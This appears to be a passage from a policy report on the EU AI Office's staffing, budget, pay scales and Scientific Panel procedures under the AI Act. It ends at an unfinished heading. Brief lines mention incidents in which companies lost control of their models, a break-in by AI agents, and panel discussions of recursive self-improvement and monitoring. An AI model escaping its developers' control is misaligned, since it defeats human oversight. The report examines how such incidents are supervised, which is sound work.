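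The AI Office is part of a Commission department, and its costs fall under several lines of the EU budget. The financial statement in the Council of the EU's copy shows the cost of extra supervision more precisely, because it lists the cost of the 53 full-time equivalents separately.

| Cost of the new tasks, € million | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| External staff (48 full-time equivalents, for six months in 2026) | 2.429 | 4.858 |
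| Other administrative costs for the programme | 0.213 | 1.425 |
| Officials (5 full-time equivalents) | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Other central administrative costs | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Operations | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Total | 4.107 | 7.748 |

The €4.858 million for 48 external employees works out to about €101,000 each per year. At that rate, the 38 new staff would cost about €3.8 million a year before equipment and other overheads. That is roughly one euro in every 52,000 of the EU's 2027 budget, which is €199.7 billion in commitments (the spending the EU may legally promise during the year). The sum is small enough that a refusal would reflect the EU's priorities or its staff rules more than its ability to pay.

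Most of the money would come from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital technology. For 2027, the Commission planned to move the amount from the programme's AI budget to the line that pays for running the programme. The plan therefore needs no increase in the EU budget, but using this money for supervisors leaves that much less for AI projects.

Under this arrangement, none of the 38 new recruits would be a permanent civil servant. Besides the five officials, the Commission budgeted for 43 contract agents and five seconded national experts, who are officials on loan from member states.

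Funding after 2027 is a separate problem because the Digital Europe budget in the financial statement belongs to the EU's seven-year spending plan for 2021 to 2027. The Commission provisionally budgeted about €8.2 million for the new tasks after 2027, but its July call also makes the jobs subject to the next seven-year plan, which the EU had not yet agreed in the autumn of 2026. Euronews' *EU institutions face budget cuts as member states scramble for money* (2026) reported in September, from a confidential document, that money for the EU's own institutions was becoming a target for cuts in budget talks.

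### The 2027 budget

The Commission presented its draft budget for 2027 on 10 June 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *European Commission's draft budget for 2027* (2026). Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a final version on 11 November. Parliament was due to vote on it later that month, after the Council's formal approval, according to the same service's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026).

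As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether this budget pays for the 38 posts. The overall deal sets commitments €0.2 billion (0.1%) below the Commission's draft, a change too small to indicate whether the posts were funded. The increases that the research service highlights go to areas such as humanitarian aid, research and border management. This does not show that the posts were left out, because the Commission had planned to fund them by moving money within Digital Europe, without increasing that programme's budget.

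Indirect evidence from other budget lines is mildly encouraging. During the negotiations, the Council tried to cut "other management expenditure" for one part of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, from €89.7 million to €77.4 million. The Council of the EU's *Joint text on the general budget of the European Union* (2026) shows that the final deal restored the full amount and reversed smaller cuts to similar lines. If negotiators treated Digital Europe the same way, the AI Office would get what the Commission's draft contained, but that helps only if the draft included the money for the 38.

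Budget line 02 01 30 01, "Support expenditure for the Digital Europe programme", is the place to look for a firmer answer. The Commission planned to put €6.3 million on that line in 2027 for the new tasks. Even full funding would not guarantee 38 recruits, because the line covers external staff and other costs, and the Commission decides how to use the money. In the July call, it also reserved the right to change how it allocates the posts.

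The Commission had good reason to pay for new supervisors from a programme, because permanent posts would probably have been harder to obtain. Those posts come under the budget's administration heading, which was already under strain. It needed €910.7 million from a special instrument in the 2027 deal, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

### Calls for a larger office

In December 2024, Voss called for more than 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone by the end of 2025. In July 2026 the units had 72 people, or 36% of 200. If all 38 new staff joined these units and nobody left, they would have 110, or 55%.

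Voss based the figure of 200 on the size of the team Virkkunen had promised for enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because he wanted equal ambition for AI. The comparison is partly justified, since the Commission supervises large technology companies directly under both laws. But it does not show how much work AI supervision involves, so having fewer than 200 staff is not in itself evidence that incident reports will go unread.

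Another widely repeated demand is for 160 staff by 2030. AI Founders attributes it to an open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts, but the number predates that article. In May 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cited a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI models. Soares describes what may be the same open letter, which SaferAI helped to organise, as a call to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve", and mentions no staffing target.

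Pour Demain's recommendation covers only staff who supervise general-purpose models, whereas the target of 160 that the AI Office missed in 2025 covered the whole office. An office of 160 could still have fewer than 80 people supervising those models. The 38 new posts might not close much of the gap, because the Commission justified them by the additional AI systems it has to supervise. The two kinds of work may overlap, though, since the July call is for technologists to evaluate both models and systems.

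Criticism continued after the enforcement powers took effect. According to Uuk, Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Uuk also summarises a New York Times investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement. The reporters also pointed to the Act's exemption for testing before a model's release, which hiring more staff would not change.

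The Commission has answered concerns about capacity partly by pointing to its staff's skills. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical means to enforce its rules on advanced models. Virkkunen answered that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, as Pisonero Hernández reported. The unit has just over 40 people, so at least 21 have such backgrounds. That many would be useful for investigating a break-in, but cybersecurity experience helps less with a discriminatory hiring tool.

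Virkkunen also pointed to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos. ENISA supports both the Commission department that contains the AI Office and that department's own cybersecurity unit. The AI Office can therefore ask ENISA for advice on an attack, but would still have to run the case itself. In the reply as reported, Virkkunen does not commit ENISA to a number of staff or hours for AI incidents.

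Another argument for a modest office is that few companies need close supervision. Touzet told Soares that the office should focus its limited resources on the few providers developing the most capable models. According to Transformer, 27 companies had signed the Code of Practice by mid-September 2025, and only some of them make systemic-risk models. Even if the office had to watch all 27 closely, the two units' 72 people would provide more than two per company.

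Touzet offered this as a way to cope with scarcity, not as a reason to accept it, and the argument works better for models than for the AI systems that the AI Omnibus added. One provider can sell many systems built on the same model, and the AI Office now has to supervise all those within its remit. The Commission's financial statement called them a "vast range of AI systems" and included the number of these systems among its progress indicators. The office's workload will increasingly depend on that number, even if the number of companies stays small.

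## Hiring and pay at the AI Office

Money for another 38 posts will help with incident reports only if suitable people apply, accept the terms and stay. The July 2026 call for about 40 contract agents (employees on fixed-term contracts, outside the permanent civil service) sets out most of those terms. This section applies them to a hypothetical applicant, a Polish security specialist who is single, has no children, lives in Warsaw and has worked in the field for eight years since graduating.

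### From application to offer

The applicant had to fill in an online form by noon on 8 September 2026 and choose one of the four profiles, in this case technology specialist. She also had to register in the database of EPSO, the EU institutions' joint recruitment office, because the European Commission selects only from that database.

The Commission keeps the application forms and searches them whenever a job becomes vacant. It may ask the best-matched applicants to sit EPSO's computer-based multiple-choice tests, invite them to an interview, or both. People can apply before taking the tests but must pass before the Commission can hire them, and passing doesn't guarantee an offer.

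The European Commission's notice for a legal officer, published the same month, describes the later steps in more detail. A panel interviews candidates in English and possibly a second official language, and candidates who don't get an interview hear nothing. The successful candidate supplies proof of qualifications, has a medical check and starts a nine-month probation. The July call adds that conflict-of-interest rules apply, which could matter to anyone who owns shares in an AI company.

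The jobs will open during 2027, so someone who applied on the last day will wait almost four months, and possibly more than 15. A good security specialist can easily find other work in that time. A specialist who starts in September 2027 will still be on probation that December, when the first mandatory reports on high-risk AI systems can arrive.

All this depends on the EU budget. The European Parliament gave the 2027 budget final approval in late November, by 406 votes to 184, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026). That approval does not establish whether the budget includes money for these jobs.

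Recruitment also takes up existing staff's time. In July, the regulation and compliance unit advertised for an administrative assistant, and the European Commission listed helping to recruit enforcement staff as a possible key task. The assistant might screen applications, organise interviews and keep in touch with candidates.

### Which conditions the Commission could change

Contract agents work under the Conditions of Employment of Other Servants, an EU regulation that the Commission cannot amend on its own. The Commission can revise its own rules under that regulation, chiefly a 2017 decision on how it hires and uses contract agents.

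| Condition | Where the rule comes from | Can the Commission change it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| EU citizenship | Staff law | No, though the law allows individual exceptions |
| Thorough knowledge of one official EU language and satisfactory knowledge of a second | Staff law | No |
| Limit of six years | Staff law | No |
| Pay scale and allowances | Staff law | No |
| First contract of one year | The Commission's call | Yes |
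| Length of each renewal | The 2017 decision | Yes, up to the six-year limit |
| Grade and step on entry | The 2017 decision | Partly, within the legal pay scale |
| Work in Brussels | The Commission's call | Probably |
| Recruitment only if the budget allows | The EU budget | No, but it decides how to allocate posts |

The language rule excludes fewer people than the citizenship rule, since many European engineers speak English as well as their first language. In the legal officer notice, "thorough" means level C1 (roughly advanced) on the common European scale, and "satisfactory" means B2 (roughly upper intermediate). An Irish engineer who speaks only English would not meet the language rule, even though the selection takes place mainly in English.

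The degree requirement is another barrier. The July call sets no minimum work experience for technology specialists, though it does for legal officers. But the legal officer notice requires at least three years of completed university study for function group IV, which covers both specialists and lawyers, and an authority in a member state must have issued or recognised the diploma. Some able security researchers are self-taught and would not qualify without a degree.

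The short contract may be the hardest term for many candidates to accept. The Polish applicant would have to leave Warsaw, and perhaps a permanent job, for a one-year contract. It would come up for renewal in 2028, the first year of a seven-year EU budget that does not exist yet. She could stay on this type of contract for at most six years.

The Commission can offer some contract agents indefinite contracts, but only in "offices, agencies, delegations or representations". The AI Office is none of these, despite its name, because it is a Commission directorate. The July call therefore uses the other type of contract, under Article 3b of the Conditions of Employment, which has the six-year limit.

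### What a technology specialist earns

The pay tables in force since 1 July 2025 are in the Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 annual update of the remuneration and pensions of the officials* (2025). Function group IV has six grades, from 13 to 18, each with seven steps. Recruits normally start at grade 13, 14 or 16, depending on their experience. The experience thresholds below come from the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025). An unofficial guide to EU jobs, euemployment.eu (2026), gives the same thresholds for the Commission.

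| Entry grade | Professional experience | Basic salary per month | Basic salary per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Under 5 years | €4,449 | €53,392 |
| 14 | 5 to 17 years | €5,034 | €60,410 |
| 16 | 17 years or more | €6,445 | €77,335 |

With eight years of experience, the applicant would enter at grade 14, step 1. She would also receive a 16% expatriation allowance, because she is not Belgian and has not lived or worked mainly in Belgium during the past five years. EU employees pay no national income tax on their salaries, but they pay a tax to the EU, along with pension and insurance contributions.

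| Monthly pay in Brussels, single expatriate without children | Amount |
|---|---|
| Basic salary | €5,034.18 |
| Expatriation allowance | + €805.47 |
| Pay before deductions | €5,839.65 |
| Pension contribution (14.1% of basic salary) | − €709.82 |
| Health, accident and unemployment insurance | − €110.75 |
| EU tax (estimate) | − €385.00 |
| Solidarity levy (estimate) | − €28.00 |
| Take-home pay | €4,606.08 |

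This is about €55,000 a year after tax. The tax, levy and insurance amounts follow euemployment.eu, which describes its calculation as indicative. The site still uses the old pension rate of 13.1%, but the staff union newsletter *US Flash July 2026* (Union Syndicale, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 14.1% on 1 July 2026. The increase costs the applicant about €50 a month.

Official figures support the estimate. *Remuneration* (2025), from the EU's fusion energy body, Fusion for Energy, calculates net pay of €4,793.81 a month for a grade 13 expatriate at Cadarache in France. Pay there is 13.6% above the Brussels level to reflect living costs, so the same person would take home about €4,220 in Brussels. The basic salary one grade up is €585 higher, so taking home about €400 more is plausible.

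Take-home pay varies a lot with personal circumstances. A colleague with identical experience who had already spent five years at a Brussels think tank would not receive the expatriation allowance and would take home about €3,900. A married expatriate with two children could receive around €6,450. The scale therefore favours specialists who bring a family from abroad over young specialists already living in Brussels, although the AI Office may need both equally.

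Union Syndicale expects the annual salary update, due at the end of 2026 and backdated to July, to exceed 3%. That would add at least €151 a month to the applicant's basic salary. She would also move up one step every two years, so after four years her basic salary would be €5,246 at current rates, only 4.2% more than when she started.

### How that compares with other pay

This is good pay by general European standards. The average full-time salary in the EU was €41,500 in 2025, according to Eurostat data reported in The Brussels Times' *EU wages rise 4.3%, but sharp pay gaps persist across borders* (2026). The applicant's basic salary is 46% higher, before counting the expatriation allowance and the low EU tax.

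But average pay varies widely between countries. It was €64,400 in Ireland, €73,500 in Denmark and €85,600 in Luxembourg, all above her basic salary of €60,410. For an experienced engineer in Copenhagen, joining the AI Office may mean a pay cut, at least before tax.

Leading AI companies pay far more. In autumn 2025, Transformer reported that their technical staff could easily earn packages worth seven figures in dollars, and in some cases hundreds of millions. One million dollars was then worth about €845,000, or 12 times the applicant's €70,000 a year before deductions. A company package usually includes shares and bonuses, whose value can fall, while her €70,000 consists of salary and an allowance, but adjusting for shares or tax would not come close to closing the gap.

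Transformer took its salary range for the AI Office, $55,000 to $120,000, from job advertisements of the time. The lower end is below the starting salary in function group IV, so the range probably covers assistants or other junior staff, not only technology specialists.

Transformer reported only that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, could pay more than typical civil service jobs. Any salary figure for the institute would need converting to take-home pay before comparison with the €4,606, because its staff pay UK income tax.

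Pay also differs between types of staff within the Commission. EU Careers' *Darba alga*, the salary page of the EU's recruitment portal, lists starting pay of up to about €4,400 a month for contract agents and €6,000 for officials. At current rates, an administrator in the lowest graduate grade, AD 5, starts on €6,153, 22% more than the applicant's basic salary. According to euemployment.eu, contract agents in function group IV often do much the same work as temporary agents in grades AD 5 and AD 6. The applicant might therefore earn considerably less than a colleague doing a similar job.

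### Slow hiring and a small pool of candidates

Transformer's autumn 2025 investigation is the most detailed public account of the AI Office's hiring problems. At that point the office had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Recruitment took several months, and Risto Uuk, head of EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, said some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime. The institute campaigns on AI risks and, as Transformer disclosed, donates to the centre that publishes Transformer. Uuk had an interest in a larger office, but the July 2026 call, which allows for a wait of more than a year, fits his account.

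Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the AI Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but could not compete with what AI experts earn. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales and the difficulty of finding EU citizens with such narrow expertise who were willing to live in Brussels.

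Higher pay would not solve all of the AI Office's hiring problems. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said the pool of European AI specialists was very small, and that many moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London, Paris, Amsterdam and Barcelona. If few qualified people exist, better offers from the AI Office would partly draw them from other European employers. National authorities, which will need some of the same skills, could be among the employers that lose them.

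Transformer also reported that pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities had slowed hiring further. Baneth thought this pressure was an implicit political wish and doubted that any hard rule existed. The legal officer notice supports that doubt. It encourages applications from countries with too few Commission staff, but says candidates will be chosen on merit and reserves no jobs for any nationality.

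The countries on that list are Austria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia and Sweden. They are more than half of the member states, so a preference for their citizens would still leave a sizeable pool. The list includes the three countries with the EU's highest average salaries, Denmark, Ireland and Luxembourg, which suggests that pay may deter some applicants. But it also includes Poland, Latvia and Slovakia, where Brussels salaries should look attractive. Nationality could affect a close decision between two candidates even if the published rules don't show it, and there is no public evidence of how often that happens at the AI Office.

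### Who joined and who left

The AI Office has nevertheless attracted some strong candidates, some of whom evidently valued the chance to enforce the first comprehensive AI law more than higher pay. The first employee of its safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. The Commission also recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024.

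These examples show that the office can hire excellent people, but give little evidence of whether it can hire enough of them. The three well-known hires could all have joined because the job was new and unusual. The 27 specialists are better evidence, since recruitment on that scale is close to what the office now plans for 2027. Even so, according to Uuk's summary, the New York Times reported in September that the office was still building the technical knowledge it needs for enforcement.

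No turnover rate for the AI Office appears to be public. Transformer found through public LinkedIn posts that at least two employees moved to the UK institute in 2025. Two people are less than 2% of a staff of over 125, which would be a low turnover rate for any employer, but Transformer counted only moves to that one institute. Even two departures could hurt the office if both people had the same rare skill.

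The six-year limit makes some turnover unavoidable. If the office kept 38 contract agents and each stayed the full six years, it would still lose an average of more than six a year, just when they knew the most about particular companies and past incidents. In practice, departures would be more frequent, since most people look for another job before their contract ends. Agents hired in 2027 would also reach the limit together in 2033, unless the office staggered their start dates or some left early.

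### The UK institute as a rival

The UK institute was twice the size of the AI Office when Transformer compared them. It had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. These numbers are more than a year old, and the AI Office has since grown.

The AI safety unit is a fairer comparison than the whole office because its work is most similar to the institute's. It had 38 people in July 2026, fewer than half the number of technical staff the institute had a year earlier.

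Britain gave its AI Security Institute more freedom to hire than the AI Office has. The institute advertises that it can employ people of nearly all nationalities in many technical roles, while the AI Office can normally recruit only EU citizens. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Transformer that its founders had deliberately freed it from much of the government's bureaucracy so that it could work like a start-up.

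The AI Office could not simply copy the institute's mix of staff, however, because it enforces a law and the institute does not. The institute's researchers can choose what to study and publish what they learn, without having to build a case that will stand up in court. The AI Office handles confidential evidence that could lead to a fine, and it needs lawyers, paralegals and people who track deadlines. Foreign nationality might also be more sensitive in an official who investigates foreign companies, but that supports security checks as much as a citizenship rule.

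The narrower pool of nationalities, the fixed pay scale and the months of waiting explain the AI Office's slow hiring of technical staff better than enforcement does. A security specialist needs the same skills to test a model in London as in Brussels, and the Act makes hiring such people more urgent, since the AI Office already receives incident reports.

### What the rules allow

The Commission can do little about basic pay. The Official Journal's tables include allowances for families, expatriation and shift work, but none for scarce technical skills. The Commission does control how it grades new recruits, and it could revise its 2017 decision to give rare expertise more weight. Placing the Polish applicant in grade 16 instead of grade 14 would raise her basic salary by 28%, to €6,445 a month. Lawyers and other contract agents would probably ask for the same treatment, and the staff law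 might limit how far the Commission could go. Even the highest step of grade 18 pays about €112,000 a year, far below a seven-figure package.

Hiring specialists as temporary agents would be a better option under present law. Temporary agents also have fixed-term contracts, but the Commission can hire them for "highly specialised tasks", a description that fits model evaluation and security work well. As an administrator in grade AD 7, the applicant would start on €7,876 a month, 56% more than as a contract agent in grade 14. However, temporary agents would probably need posts funded from the tight administrative budget instead of the Digital Europe Programme. The Commission might be able to afford a few such posts for the rarest skills, but not 38.

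The Commission's plan already includes five national experts on secondment. Seconded experts can bring useful skills without a full recruitment process and take experience of incident reports back home. But the national authorities that would have to lend them may also be short of experts, and five people cannot replace a permanent team. Borrowing staff from AI companies would be riskier, because those staff might later have to investigate their own employer or its competitors.

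Longer contracts look like the easiest improvement. The Commission could offer a first contract of two or three years, which would cost no more per month and would make moving to Brussels less risky. It probably offers only one year because the budget after 2027 is uncertain. Keeping a contract agent for more than six years would require a change in the law or a different kind of job. The agent could, for example, become a permanent official by passing a competition, but would have to find time to prepare for it.

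The Commission could also base some jobs where specialists already live. EU pay reflects local living costs, so the applicant's basic salary would be about €5,719 in Paris and €4,652 in Barcelona. A small team in Paris might attract people who would never move to Brussels, but case teams of lawyers and technologists work more easily in one place, especially when they handle confidential evidence. The legal officer notice already lists teleworking as a possibility, which may help with ordinary analysis.

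Faster recruitment would probably help most in the short term. According to the July call, the Commission looks for candidates each time a vacancy arises, then tests and interviews them. It could instead test and interview the strongest applicants while it waits for funding, and make offers as soon as the budget allows. If the funding never came, a few days of interviews would be wasted, but leaving a post unfilled is much worse. Telling unsuccessful applicants promptly would take almost no effort and might persuade some to apply again.

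Changing the staff law would take much longer. The European Court of Auditors (2024) examined whether the rules gave EU institutions enough flexibility to meet their recruitment needs, and intended its findings to inform any reform. The European Commission is separately reviewing its own organisation, with an outside group chaired by Catherine Day, partly to cut unnecessary bureaucracy. Union Syndicale expects a decision soon on possible reform of the staff rules, but warns that staff have tended to bear the burden of budget cuts in earlier reforms. A new law could therefore make jobs at the AI Office less attractive, and is unlikely to be in place in time for the hiring the office hopes to do in 2027.

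## The Scientific Panel and the Lead Scientific Adviser

While the AI Office waits for new recruits, it can call on the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts who advise the office and national authorities on applying the AI Act, mainly to general-purpose models. Article 68 of the Act sets out the panel's tasks, Article 69 gives member states access to its experts, and Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. Most of the practical rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

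### How the Commission chose the members

The Commission took applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025 and appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The appointment came two months before the AI Office could start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to have a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of research on AI or its effects, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. The areas include testing what models can do, cyberattacks, the theft of model weights and discrimination. The Commission aimed the call at general-purpose AI, so the AI Office will probably find more suitable experts for a break-in by AI agents than a national authority will for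 a faulty medical scanner.

At least four-fifths of the members must be citizens of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which apply much of EU law. Each of these countries should have between one and three members if it has suitable applicants. On the European Commission's list of November 2026, 49 of the 60 members came from these countries, one more than the minimum. Every EU country had at least one member, but Liechtenstein had none. The other 11 members, including the prominent Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, came from countries such as Canada, the United States, Britain and China. The AI Office could not normally employ people from these countries.

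Most members work at universities. They nominated as chair Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, and as vice-chair Nicolas Moës.

Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. The first term ends around June 2028, six months after mandatory reports on high-risk AI systems can start and before the rules apply to AI embedded in products covered by safety law. Unless their terms are renewed, the current members will therefore deal mostly with general-purpose models.

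### Independence, pay and time

Panel members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publish a declaration of interests that includes those of their close family. It covers the past five years, including jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, seats on advisory bodies and research funding, as well as current investments. Former employees of AI companies can join the panel, but the Commission must consider possible conflicts each time it assigns a task. The Commission can dismiss members who break the rules.

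A commentary in Tech Policy Press, published during the selection, argued that the best experts often have some link to industry, such as a research grant or a contract to test models. The author thought this acceptable as long as enough members had no such ties and the group as a whole was impartial. The rules are stricter than this about a member's own contracts with providers. They can allow grants to the member's university, but the member has to declare them.

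Panel membership is unpaid, apart from travel expenses. The Commission pays members only for working as a rapporteur (the expert who leads a task) or contributor on tasks the AI Office requested. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently receive no fee.

Neither the call nor the regulation sets a number of hours for members. The Commission expects them to attend meetings "systematically", prepare for them, comment on drafts and put "the necessary effort" into the tasks they accept. A member with a full-time university job could meet these terms by working anywhere from a few days to several weeks a year.

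### How a qualified alert works

The panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. The Act presumes that a model meets these conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model whose training took fewer operations but which has equivalent capabilities or impact.

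Neither trigger for an alert requires a serious incident. Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in met the Act's definition of one, but the panel could issue an alert about the model without settling this. Bias in a single hiring tool in Spain would probably be too local for an alert, but the same bias in a model that hiring tools use across Europe might be enough.

An alert from the scientific panel must give the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. Members don't need the AI Office's permission to prepare one. To issue it, they need a simple majority of the whole panel, or 31 of 60 votes, even if some members abstain. The Future of Life Institute had recommended a simple majority in its comments on the draft rules. After the vote, the panel sends the alert through a secure online interface and can later correct or withdraw it there.

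The AI Office has two weeks to decide how to respond to an alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start when it receives the answer. It can then demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model or request corrective measures. Before taking any of these steps, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The panel's secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as a systemic-risk model, and its provider would then have to report serious incidents under Article 55.

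If the AI Office decides not to use its powers, it closes the alert. The regulation doesn't require it to give the panel reasons for this, although it must give reasons when it refuses a request for help or information.

The AI Office can also investigate without an alert. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 without any publicly known alert about their models. The main practical advantage of an alert is that it requires a decision within two weeks. A company's incident report under Article 55 has no such deadline and could wait for months.

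### How authorities ask for advice, and what they pay

When the AI Office wants advice, the Commission consults the panel's chair and can appoint a rapporteur and two contributors. It considers the candidates' expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and security concerns, and must consult them before making the appointments. The Commission can also ask a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf under Article 92, which is the closest members come to investigating an incident themselves.

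A national market surveillance authority that wants the panel's help must send its request through the AI Office, state the purpose, and show that the help is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office then weighs the request against the panel's capacity and the needs of other member states. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission appoints three experts in the same way as for its own tasks.

The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete request, which is too long for the first decision on an incident. In the hiring-tool example, the Spanish authority receives the report on 16 March 2028 and must take measures by 23 March. Even if it asks for help on the day the report arrives, the AI Office can take until 30 March to accept or refuse, and the experts start work only after that. The panel could still help with the later investigation.

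A member state may have to pay for the experts' time, at the same rate as the Commission, according to Holistic AI's *Article 69*, which reproduces the Act as amended by the AI Omnibus. The original version, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 69 Access to the pool of experts by the Member States* (2024), left the level of fees to the implementing regulation. Neither the Act nor that regulation gives an amount, and the regulation refers only to the Commission's general rules on paying experts.

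The fees are probably small. At an assumed rate of €500 a day, three experts working ten days each would cost €15,000, about 15% of what the Commission budgets for one external employee for a year. The two-week wait and competition from other countries for the same 60 experts are likely to limit national authorities more than the fees.

### Whether members can read confidential incident reports

Members have no general right to read incident reports. For a particular task, the regulation gives them a way to obtain confidential information from makers of general-purpose models, but the procedure is demanding.

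To request documents from a provider, the rapporteur first needs the support of a third of the panel (20 of 60 members), and must then show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to process the request, and if it agrees, the Commission can order the provider to hand over the documents. Only the rapporteur and the contributors may see them, for a limited time, and the rapporteur must first explain how they will keep the documents safe. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

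| Step | Support needed in the panel | Time limit for the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Public hearing with outside stakeholders | 3 members and the chair | None |
| Request for a provider's documents | 20 members | 2 weeks |
| Qualified alert | 31 members | 2 weeks |
| Help for a national authority | No vote | 2 weeks |

This procedure doesn't mention incident reports that the AI Office already holds. The office could probably show a report to experts it has asked for help, because all members have signed a confidentiality declaration and have a duty of professional secrecy. But the regulation doesn't require it to, and there is no public record of whether it has. The procedure also doesn't cover a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model. In that case the national authority would have to decide what it could lawfully share.

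These limits make it harder for members to prepare an alert on their own initiative. Only a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat can request a provider's documents, and a group of members working alone may not have a rapporteur. They might have to base the alert on press reports and published research.

### What the experts can add to an inquiry

Panel members are most useful on questions that need rare expertise and a few days of thought. In the hiring-tool case, an expert on discrimination could check whether a few hundred pairs of CVs are enough to distinguish bias from chance, and whether the test separates the effect of the model from the effect of the German company's software. After a break-in by AI agents, a security expert could judge whether the cause was a badly configured test environment or a tendency of the model that would show up elsewhere. An expert on risk assessment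 could help the AI Office decide how much worse the incident might have been.

The panel cannot do the daily work of triage and follow-up, because the Commission appoints its members only task by task. Members have no duty to be on call, and the regulation forbids them to delegate, so a busy member cannot send a colleague. They cannot fine a company or compel it to answer questions, so even an expert who is certain that a company's account is wrong has to persuade the Commission to act.

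### What the panel has done so far

The European Commission announced on 3 August 2026 that the panel had recently held its first meeting. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. Members also discussed recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI) and how well people can still monitor models.

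The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This is its only publicly known contribution to an incident inquiry. This kind of work suits part-time experts because a specialist can often improve a list of questions in an afternoon.

Uuk reported that the chair and vice-chair joined a mid-November meeting of the Advisory Forum, a separate body for business, civil society and academia. Two days later the chair briefed national governments, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The panel first met in person on 23 November. Members discussed the scope of their initial work on model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They were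 therefore still planning much of their work almost six months after their appointment.

There is no public sign that the panel had issued a qualified alert by early December 2026, and the Commission's account of the November meeting doesn't mention one. The panel could still have issued an alert that wasn't made public, because the regulation requires the secretariat to publish most opinions and recommendations but doesn't expressly require it to publish alerts.

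### The Lead Scientific Adviser

The AI Office also has its own scientific adviser, though it took about two years to fill the post. When the office opened in June 2024, the scientific adviser and the head of the AI safety unit were the two senior posts still vacant, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024).

According to the job advertisement, the lead scientific adviser would lead the scientific approach to general-purpose AI in all the office's work, with a particular focus on testing models alongside the safety unit (Euronews, 2025). Applications closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant in May 2025.

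MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported that the Commission was looking for the adviser among its own staff. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argued that the EU institutions were very unlikely to already employ a suitable scientist. They expected the adviser to strongly influence recruitment, and warned that the AI Office would struggle to attract technical staff without a well-qualified leader.

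In December 2025, the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, as the first head of the safety unit. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, noted that the adviser's post was still vacant. Because Delescluse came from policy, it became more important for the adviser to be a scientist.

In July 2026, about 19 months after applications closed, the Commission chose Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, he works on the verification and control of systems whose behaviour is partly random, including autonomous systems. Verification means checking, often mathematically, that a system does what it should. His background is good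 for judging whether a company's safety tests prove what the company claims, but less useful for reconstructing a cyberattack from server logs.

The appointment met the critics' main demand, because Abate came from outside the institutions. But by then the office already had about 145 staff, including the technology specialists recruited in 2024. If Petropoulos and Reddel were right about the adviser's influence on recruitment, the office lacked that influence for its first two years. Abate could still help with the recruitment planned for 2027.

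It is unclear whether the lead scientific adviser is still a member of the panel. The Commission had appointed him to it in June, according to ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers, and still listed him as a member on 5 November, though the list may have been out of date. If he holds both roles, he sits on an independent panel that advises the office he works for, and he could vote on an alert that the office then has to assess. The Commission doesn't appear to have said whether he holds both, or whether the adviser's job is full-time.

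### Whether advisers can make up for a small staff

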